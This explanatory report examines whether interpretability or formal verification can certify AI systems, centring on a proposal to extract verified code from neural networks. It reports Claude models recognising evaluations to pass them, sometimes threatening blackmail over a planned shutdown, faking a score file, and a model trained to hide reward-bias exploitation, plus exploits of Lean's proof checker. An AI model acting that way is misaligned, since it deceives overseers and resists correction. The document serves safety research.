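# Can interpretability certify AI systems? The provable-safety critique and the proposal to turn neural networks into verified code

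## Background: what it would take to certify an AI system

Advocates of provable safety want mathematical proof, before anyone deploys an AI system, that it will stay within stated limits. Developers now rely mostly on tests. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes one of the most ambitious versions of provable safety. Developers would train neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, but would generally deploy ordinary program code instead. That code would do what the networks had learned to do and come with a proof that it meets written requirements.

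The proposal draws on the young study of what goes on inside neural networks and the much older practice of proving programs correct.

### Networks without a written algorithm

A neural network is a computation whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, first becomes a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list it receives by some of the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function σ, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A typical layer turns a list x into σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold weights. The intermediate lists are called activations. The program that runs the network is short, and whether the network translates French or plays chess depends almost entirely on the weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, can have something like a trillion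 weights.

A neural network's weights are set by training, not by a programmer. They start out random, and the training procedure repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. Developers design this procedure, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and wrapping around as a person would.

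Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The first step is difficult because a single neuron (one entry in the activations) often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are not useful parts to study, even though they are the obvious choice.

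They also define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Someone may therefore meet the definition by knowing enough to steer a model away from one bad behaviour, and still be unable to predict most of what it will do. Tegmark and Omohundro build on this difference between control and prediction. They credit interpretability with helping to diagnose and improve a system's trustworthiness, but they expect a guarantee only once its tools can turn what a network has learned into verified code.

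### A sorting function, tested and proved

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification. A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do.

Suppose a function is meant to sort lists of numbers into ascending order, and an engineer tests it on a thousand random lists. If every output is in order, that is decent evidence that the function works. But twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and lists can be much longer. A function that fails only on lists with more than a million entries could pass all thousand tests.

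To prove the function correct, the engineer first has to write down what sorting is, which is easy to get wrong. If the specification requires only that each entry of the output be no larger than the next, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same entries as the input, so the full requirement is that for every input list x, the output y is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of x.

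The proof is then an argument about the text of the program. It usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass through the loop. The simplest sorting method repeatedly picks the smallest remaining entry and puts it next in line. Its invariant is that after k passes, the first k places hold the k smallest entries in order. This is true at k = 0, and if it is true after k passes, it is true after k + 1. Once there have been as many passes as entries, the whole list is in order. The argument covers lists of any length, including lists that are never tested.

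Some widely used software has passed its tests but could not be proved correct. Tim Peters wrote the sorting method TimSort for the programming language Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer, computer scientists at the Dutch research institute CWI, estimate that the number of machines using it is well into the billions. In 2013 their group tried to prove the Java version correct but could not.

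TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, or "runs", and records their lengths in a small array before merging the runs. The array can be small only if each run is longer than the next two put together, because run lengths then grow so fast that few runs fit into even a huge list. The code checked this rule only for the three most recent runs, on the mistaken assumption that it would then hold for the rest. The researchers built an input with too many short runs, which overflowed the array and crashed the program. They fixed the error by checking the last four runs, and proved the new version correct. According to CWI, an earlier attempt to fix the error had failed.

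That proof covered part of one library and took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones. The effort required appears to have fallen considerably since. In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, quoted Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The project's own slides are not a neutral source, though the claim concerns working industrial code.

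The TimSort team could also start from an invariant that the designers had in mind, and the proof attempt showed exactly where it failed. A trained neural network comes with no invariant, right or wrong, from which to start a proof.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a string of symbols divided into steps. Each step must be an axiom or must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a small, simple program that goes through the steps and confirms that each one is legitimate. It needs no insight, and its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for writing mathematical proofs, that takes 300 lines of Python. (In a talk the same year, Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, put it at 350. Either way a person can read it.)

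Finding the proof is harder than checking it, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of length 100. If the problem splits into two independent halves of length 50, searching each half separately means going through only about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings. Programmers routinely split problems this way, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at it too. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is hard to find but anyone can confirm that it is a needle.

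The checker's result therefore does not depend on who found the proof. A sound checker would reject an invalid proof even if a dishonest AI system had written both the program and the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and humans would stay in charge of the specification, with AI assisting. Their proposal is modeled on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a specification. George Necula introduced the idea in his 1998 thesis, and early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain confusions between kinds of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to any property that matters for safety, and they want hardware that runs powerful code only if it comes with such a proof.

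All of this assumes that the checker is correct. Metamath's users run several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to let a false theorem through. Levien wrote the Python checker, *mmverify.py*. A flaw in Lean's checker, repaired on 22 July 2026, showed why using several checkers is sensible. Patrick Hulin had found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could exploit it to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one, but only if the program ran in the same process as the checker, where it could already cheat in more direct ways.

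Lean's developers fixed a worse flaw six days later. It could be exploited even under the procedure that the project recommends for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source. A separately written checker did not share the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single doctored proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the other checker. Ordinary users are unlikely to trigger such flaws by accident, but an adversary cleverer than its overseers, the kind Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, might look for them. This strengthens their case for a tiny checker, and Lean's is much larger than 300 lines.

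### What a certificate has to contain

In this dispute, certification means a claim about a system's behaviour that an outside party can check and that covers every case in a stated class, not only the cases someone tested. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which a certificate may rest on inspections and test results. The class can be narrow, such as all lists of up to a thousand numbers.

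*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for such a strict standard because AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which society already holds to exceptionally rigorous standards. Testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Tests also assume that future inputs will resemble current ones. For example, a million safe miles are weaker evidence that a self-driving car is safe once human drivers have learned to cut in front of it.

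Any guarantee of this kind needs a specification, a description of the surroundings in which the system will run, and a proof that someone else can check. The description of the surroundings is the easiest to overlook. For a sorting function, it is little more than an assumption that the computer works. For a program that controls a drug pump, what it must cover depends on what is being guaranteed. A limit of ten millilitres an hour concerns only the program's output, but "never harm the patient" cannot be stated without a formal account of what the drug does to the patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues call such an account a "world model". They also accept a proof that the probability of harm stays below some bound when nobody can prove that harm will never happen.

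Gaps in the specification and in assumptions about a program's surroundings cause problems even in small programs. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven (2026) posted to the forum Hacker News in April, describes two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proof. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification did not cover. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, the layer of software underneath the program, which the proof assumed to be correct.

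### Who is involved

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper is broader than Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto because it allows any method that yields a quantitative guarantee, including methods that don't examine the network's internals. Its first author, David Dalrymple, launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Co-author Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it no longer made sense to pay a team to build specialised AI for the programme, because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Since May 2026 the money has gone mainly towards cybersecurity and tools for verifying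 software.

Interpretability researchers form a separate but not hostile camp, and Tegmark co-authored the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Most interpretability researchers have more immediate uses in mind than a proof covering every input. These include monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and editing their behaviour.

The sharpest doubts come from people who know and like formal methods. The maintainer of Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on automatically generated inputs, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model of a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools. He also doubted that explicit software would match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest, an objection to the extraction plan in particular. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected that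 proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. In the comments on Dickson's essay, a proponent who wrote of "Max and my approach" answered that engineers should design systems from the start so that their safety can be verified, which concedes much of the difficulty of verifying existing systems.

### The proposed pipeline

Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get from a network to code. A capable enough AI system might write down what it knows, much as a physicist can write out the laws of motion, or another AI system with full access to the network's weights might work out the algorithm. This report uses "code distillation" to mean extracting the algorithm a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary program code. In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark showed it working for binary addition, which he called a toy example. In the abstract of *Neural network interpretability*, a lecture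 posted on 1 September 2026, Tegmark (2026) still described getting AI systems to export what they have learned into verified code as the "ultimate interpretability challenge".

In full, the plan runs as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the task.
2. Understand it, by working out from its weights what algorithm it has learned.
3. Extract that algorithm as ordinary program code.
4. Specify, in mathematical terms, what the code must and must not do. People keep control of this step, with AI assistance.
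5. Prove that the code meets the specification. An AI system searches for the proof and a small checker confirms it.
6. Deploy the code with its proof attached, and leave the network behind.

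## Why partial understanding of a network does not certify it

If researchers could certify a network by studying its insides, they could stop at step 2 of this plan and deploy the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro think this will not work for systems more capable than people. Their reasons appear in different parts of their paper, and together they make roughly this argument:

1. A certificate covers every input in a stated class.
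2. Interpretability explains part of what a network computes, often on only some inputs. The rest is a remainder that nobody has explained.
3. The remainder can change what the network does. An adversary, or the network itself if it is capable enough, may find a way to act through it.
4. An explanation of a network is therefore evidence about its behaviour, and not a certificate.

### How a small remainder can matter

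If researchers have explained nearly everything a network does, it is tempting to think that whatever is left can't do much harm. A small example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a network outputs a single number s and is safe as long as s never goes above 1. Researchers have split the computation into a part f that they understand and a remainder r, so that for every input x

s(x) = f(x) + r(x).

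They have proved that f(x) never goes above 0.8, so the network is safe if r(x) never goes above 0.2. They measure r on a large sample of inputs and find that the average of r² is only 0.0001. The average would be the same if r were 0 on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs and 1 on the other, where s could be as high as 1.8.

If inputs arrived at random, one failure in ten thousand might be acceptable for some uses, but an attacker will look for the inputs that cause failures. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues, which concluded that training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it leaves a model open to prompts that bring the behaviour out. That result concerns training, but an incomplete explanation of a network has the same weakness. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that guardrails try to prevent harm, but that trying is not enough against a superintelligent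 adversary.

In this example, a partial explanation would be enough if someone proved that r never goes above 0.2 on any input. The network would then be safe even though nobody understood r. Some researchers are working on proofs of this kind, which include an explicit error term for whatever the explanation misses. Partial understanding certifies a network only if someone has also proved a limit on what the unexplained part can do. The usual measures of an explanation's quality, such as the share of variance it accounts for, don't provide that limit, because they are averages over sample inputs.

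Researchers can also be wrong about the part they believe they understand, which the example doesn't account for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that looked valid but contradicted each other. Other plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanations of networks like other scientific theories, which evidence can refute but never prove. That may be too pessimistic, since a trained network is a fixed mathematical object and someone could in principle prove that an explanation matches it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do single out proofs about networks as a promising approach.

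### Diagnosing, improving and guaranteeing

Tegmark and Omohundro still consider interpretability useful. In 2023 they claimed that the field had made more fundamental progress in a year than all of traditional neuroscience. They say its goals are to diagnose how trustworthy a system is, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it.

These goals require different things of an explanation. To diagnose a fault, a researcher has to find one input on which something goes wrong, and can confirm it by running the network. To improve the network, the researcher changes something and compares its behaviour before and after. Both are possible even when part of the network remains unexplained. A guarantee requires showing that no bad input exists, and failing to find one doesn't show that. This is a familiar limit of testing, and it also applies to searching a network's activations.

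They propose running the explanation instead of the network. In the example above, that means writing f as a program and deploying f alone. The remainder no longer runs, so a proof about f covers everything the deployed software computes. They think this is more realistic than proving something about a language model itself, whose inner workings look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

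In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one commenter wrote that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might hide. Someone replied that what researchers currently call understanding may miss a good deal. An explanation typically keeps the exact numerical strength of each component, and those numbers could carry information that the component's description leaves out. Parts that each make sense could also combine into something nobody expected.

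That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust extracted code because it looks sensible. It matters less for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which doesn't require anyone to understand the code. The proof covers how the parts interact, but an unwanted behaviour that the specification overlooks could still carry over from the network to the code. The remainder may also have been useful, so dropping it could reduce performance.

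### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the *only* path to controllable AI of human ability or beyond. They start from Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computer has a finite number of states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

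Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem, that some true statements have no proof, doesn't apply to a finite machine, because axioms can describe such a machine completely. The theorem concerns theories that can express arithmetic on all the infinitely many whole numbers.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that every precisely stated safety property of a finite system has either a proof or a violation. Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't prevent us from verifying such a system, because we can check its states directly. For example, anyone can list the states that an eight-state traffic-light controller can reach and check whether any of them shows green in both directions. If none does, the list is a proof of safety. If one does, the steps that lead to it show how to violate the property.

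A proof that a system is safe might be too long to write down. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write a proof that goes through those inputs one at a time. Shorter proofs exist when a system has structure that settles many cases at once, as the invariant did for the sorting program. But Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof, and most computer scientists believe that some true statements about finite circuits have no proof of manageable length. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody can prove it, and the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a violation exists.

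A violation can also exist but be infeasible to find. For example, a digital signature shows that a message comes from whoever holds a secret key. A forger might guess the key, so it is false that nobody without the key can ever produce a valid signature. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, so guessing is hopeless however intelligent the forger is. Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan uses cryptographic signatures to control hardware. They write that a powerful AI "may well" find a violation, which allows for such cases but makes their conclusion a prediction about AI instead of a consequence of the theorem.

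It is a reasonable prediction for current neural networks, whose flaws are much easier to find than a cryptographic key, as ChatGPT's first users showed. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer code to networks, since both run on finite machines. The reason to prefer code is the hope that proofs about it will be shorter.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel. If a system is safe but nobody has proved it, people have to decide whether to use it based on evidence alone. An adversary can fake evidence or manipulate the people who weigh it, but can't fake a valid proof. This applies to interpretability because a capable model might learn to arrange its internal computations so that the available tools can't read them. Nanda lists the same possibility among his reasons for not relying on those tools.

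### How much of current models researchers can explain

The remainder in current models is large, though no single number measures it. Much recent work has relied on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry, or "feature", will stand for something recognisable, such as a place or an emotion. The sum never matches the activations exactly, and the difference corresponds to r in the example above.

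Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At the end of 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that the team had been disappointed by what ambitious interpretability had achieved, in its own work and in other people's. The team had found designs that lowered reconstruction error, but perfect reconstruction seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody knew what an error of a given size implied about what the tool could do. The team had also predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, which proved largely false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

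In 2025, a commenter on Nanda's essay about deceptive AI informally estimated that no explanation that they knew of had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of the small part of a model it set out to explain. Nanda also says that a near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still feels "far out of reach".

Another method, circuit tracing, follows a computation from feature to feature and produces a diagram of how the model arrived at a particular output. Each diagram describes one prompt, so even a perfect diagram would cover only one of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

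Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have since tried to find something that holds across prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It starts from the activations h at some layer of the model and asks how a small change in h would affect the activations h_final at the last layer, both at that point in the text and at later ones. The researchers average the answer over a thousand texts:

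J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The lens multiplies h by J and applies the model's own final step for choosing words. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The patterns that the lens picks out are called the J-space.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. A median of 6–7% of the variance in the pattern representing a particular concept lay inside the J-space. But this small part strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

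This doesn't mean researchers understand a tenth of Claude, because variance doesn't measure importance and other methods explain some of what lies outside the J-space. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, Claude's multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents. That is encouraging for efforts to catch deliberate scheming, which presumably takes several steps of reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, though Nanda has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

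Computation outside the J-space is a problem for certification. Without the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. The researchers also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A harmful habit might likewise operate where the lens doesn't reach. The researchers write that they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the model's layers, and sometimes gives results elsewhere that the researchers can't interpret.

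One of their experiments comes close to measuring the remainder. They trained a small Claude model to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task, then tested it without interruptions. Its score on a test of deception, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The lens showed that words such as "honest" had become more prominent in the J-space, so the researchers removed 63 such patterns. The score rose only to 0.23, so some of what made the model more honest was either in patterns they hadn't removed or in changes the lens doesn't capture.

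### What interpretability has found in audits

Interpretability has nevertheless helped researchers find problems that ordinary tests missed. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers identified a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Since the subtraction only partly removed the recognition, the true rate may not be 8% either.

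Anthropic later used the Jacobian lens on a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values.

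These are important successes at diagnosis. In each, the researchers found something, which a partial tool can do. It is much less clear what they could have concluded from finding nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates this with another experiment, on a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, but the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, showed neither word at the same positions. An auditor who had only the logit lens would have got a clean result on a model with a hidden goal, and the Jacobian lens may have blind spots too.

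### What interpretability researchers claim

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* explains why Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards against advanced AI. The tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure them against. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special cases. Above all, he doesn't see how anyone could rigorously prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, or whether doing so would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says we learn little from a failure to do so. His argument is very close to Tegmark and Omohundro's, although he is one of the best-known people in the field they criticise.

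In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't being deceptive, and added, "I also don't think anything else is going to be able to provide it." He wants several imperfect safeguards instead, each of which may catch what the others miss. His team now picks problems on which it can measure success and tries the simplest methods first. It still thinks more ambitious work is worth doing and doesn't rule out its success. Some readers thought the change was long overdue, but another objected that scientific breakthroughs rarely come from research that has to be justified in advance.

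If testing misses one dangerous model in ten, an interpretability check misses three in ten, and the misses are unrelated, then the two together miss only three in a hundred. The interpretability check is therefore worth adding even though it is much less reliable than testing. Tegmark and Omohundro's critique does not count against using interpretability this way. But the calculation does not hold if a model is capable enough to recognise and defeat both checks, because the misses are then related.

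Few interpretability researchers now claim that their methods could certify a model, so the critique is partly out of date as an attack on the field. But the hope remains. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Claiming to block all of them means making a claim about every input. The critique therefore still applies in full, because a tool that explains part of a model could help block many jailbreaks but couldn't show that none were left.

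The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests about systems far more capable than people. Nanda sees three choices: not building such systems, relying on less capable AI to discover better methods first, or deploying them without fully reliable safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro think there is a fourth, deploying only systems that have been proved safe.

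## Why not prove things about the neural network itself

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a developer could write a specification and try to prove that the network itself meets it, without extracting code first. This does not require understanding the network, just as the earlier example did not require understanding the remainder r once someone had proved a limit on it. Computer scientists call this neural network verification and have held an annual competition for it since 2020.

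### Splitting the problem into cases

A property of a network consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. Suppose a network recognises road signs in small photographs of 3,072 brightness values each. An engineer takes one photograph of a stop sign and considers every image in which each value differs from the original by at most a small amount ε. The property is that the network scores "stop" above every other sign for all of these images. Researchers call this local robustness, and they care about it because attackers can fool image classifiers with changes that people don't notice.

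There are too many images to test one at a time. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

The engineer can use the structure of the network instead. In many networks σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is positive for every image in the region, the engineer can remove the ReLU, since it changes nothing. If the input is always negative, the neuron always outputs zero. Once the engineer knows the sign at every neuron, only additions and multiplications by fixed weights remain, and standard software can quickly find the worst case.

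The difficulty comes from neurons whose sign varies within the region. Each must be treated as two cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. With 100 such neurons there are up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

### Bounding the output instead

A much faster method ignores the cases and computes a range for every number in the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The method uses each layer's ranges to compute the next layer's, up to the output. If the output range satisfies the condition, the property holds. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network, but the ranges can be far too wide to prove the property.

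A tiny network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) using two neurons with the same input, so its output is always 0. If each neuron's value ranges from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic only shows that the output lies between −1 and 1, because it does not account for the two neurons always having the same value.

The bounds from interval arithmetic get looser with depth. Suppose each layer computes 2 × ReLU(y) − ReLU(y) from the output y of the layer before. This equals ReLU(y), so if the original input is between −1 and 1, the output stays between 0 and 1 however many layers there are. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2 after one layer, −2 to 4 after two and −4 to 8 after three. After twenty layers, the upper limit is more than a million.

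Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½ and at least −½. This range is half as wide as before, but still not exact. Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer. If x is positive, the difference is x − x = 0, and otherwise it is 0 − 0 = 0.

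The strongest tools compute bounds, split a neuron into two cases if the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they have settled every case or run out of time. Good bounds can rule out huge numbers of cases at once, so a tool may need to check far fewer than 2ⁿ.

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete. A method that was always fast would therefore give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

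A small example shows why it can be hard to prove things about a neural network. A logic puzzle with k true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", can be turned into a network that takes each variable as an input between 0 and 1. For each input, two neurons compute |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only if x is 0 or 1. For each clause, another neuron computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network outputs the sum of these terms, which reaches m + k/2 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output stays below m + k/2 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

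The result means that we have to find out by experiment how far verification can go. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, because trained networks aren't built to encode logic puzzles.

### How large a network the tools can take on

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so a shortage of programmers no longer seems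 to be what holds the field back.

The networks vary enormously in size:

| Task | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

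VGGNet16 is much larger than a toy network, but the organisers set only 18 problems on it and allowed six hours in total. A network's being on the list also doesn't mean that any tool succeeded on it. A large number of weights can also make verification look harder than it is, because several of the big networks have very few inputs. When a network has only two or five inputs, a tool can cut the whole input region into small boxes and bound the output on each.

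The transformers are the most relevant entries, since large language models are transformers too. The competition's image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 weights. Some networks that combine transformer parts with other kinds of layer are larger, but they have only four or five inputs. Meta's open-weight language model Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights, roughly five million times as many as the largest of those image classifiers.

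In a written reply to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Omohundro pointed to a fair amount of work on simpler networks, but agreed that using proofs to bound the behaviour of transformers isn't likely to be practical. He would rather put a verified checker, called a gatekeeper, between the network and the world. Other researchers hope to shorten the proofs by first working out how the network does its task.

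### What counts as proved

A result from the competition is also weaker than a certificate in the sense used here. The organisers generally don't know the right answer to a problem, so if two tools disagree, they accept the reported proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample. Some tools report proofs on weaker evidence than others. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extremes, and its maker describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

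Rounding is a further problem, because many of the methods treat the numbers in a network as exact, whereas computers round them, and different software may round them differently. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. PyRAT, the French tool that came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so the problem looks solvable, but it still has to be solved for the exact software and hardware that a developer deploys.

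### Stability is not safety

Most of the image problems are about whether small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. A proof of this is useful, but it covers only images close to the ones tested. A proof for 200 photographs of road signs doesn't cover the next photograph that a car's camera takes. It also doesn't show that the network's original answers were right. If the network mistakes a certain stop sign for a speed limit sign, a tool may well prove that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

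Local robustness fits language models even less well. A harmful request need not be a slightly altered version of a harmless one, and changing one word can reasonably change the answer. The sentence classifier in the competition avoids some of this by taking as input a list of 30 numbers that represents a sentence, but a proof about that classifier does not cover whatever turned the sentence into numbers.

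The collision-avoidance networks come much closer to real safety. Their five inputs describe where two aircraft are and how they are moving, so engineers can write down conditions that pilots would recognise, such as that the network should not report that all is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Such a condition covers a whole class of dangerous situations, not just the surroundings of one recorded flight. Katz and colleagues used these networks to test their method in 2017, and they are still in the competition nine years later.

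A specification language released in 2026 extends the range of properties to those that compare two networks, or two runs of the same one, and the organisers used it to set new problems on the collision-avoidance networks. But such properties can be specified for these networks because a few numbers with a known physical meaning describe the whole situation. Nobody has a comparable description of every conversation in which a chatbot might help someone build a weapon. Neither a faster verification tool nor replacing the network with code would provide one.

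### The case for code

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for code starts from the view that neural networks are better at learning but have no special advantage once training is over. A network is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. Nothing similar works for ordinary programs. Changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and the error message gives little indication of which of the countless other programs would do better.

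A trained network only carries out a calculation, and other kinds of program can also run in parallel on the same chips, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with conventional software that does the same thing. They think the software might even be more efficient, since networks have done worse than older methods on some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known points when there are only a few inputs. Whether extracted code can match a network still has to be tested empirically.

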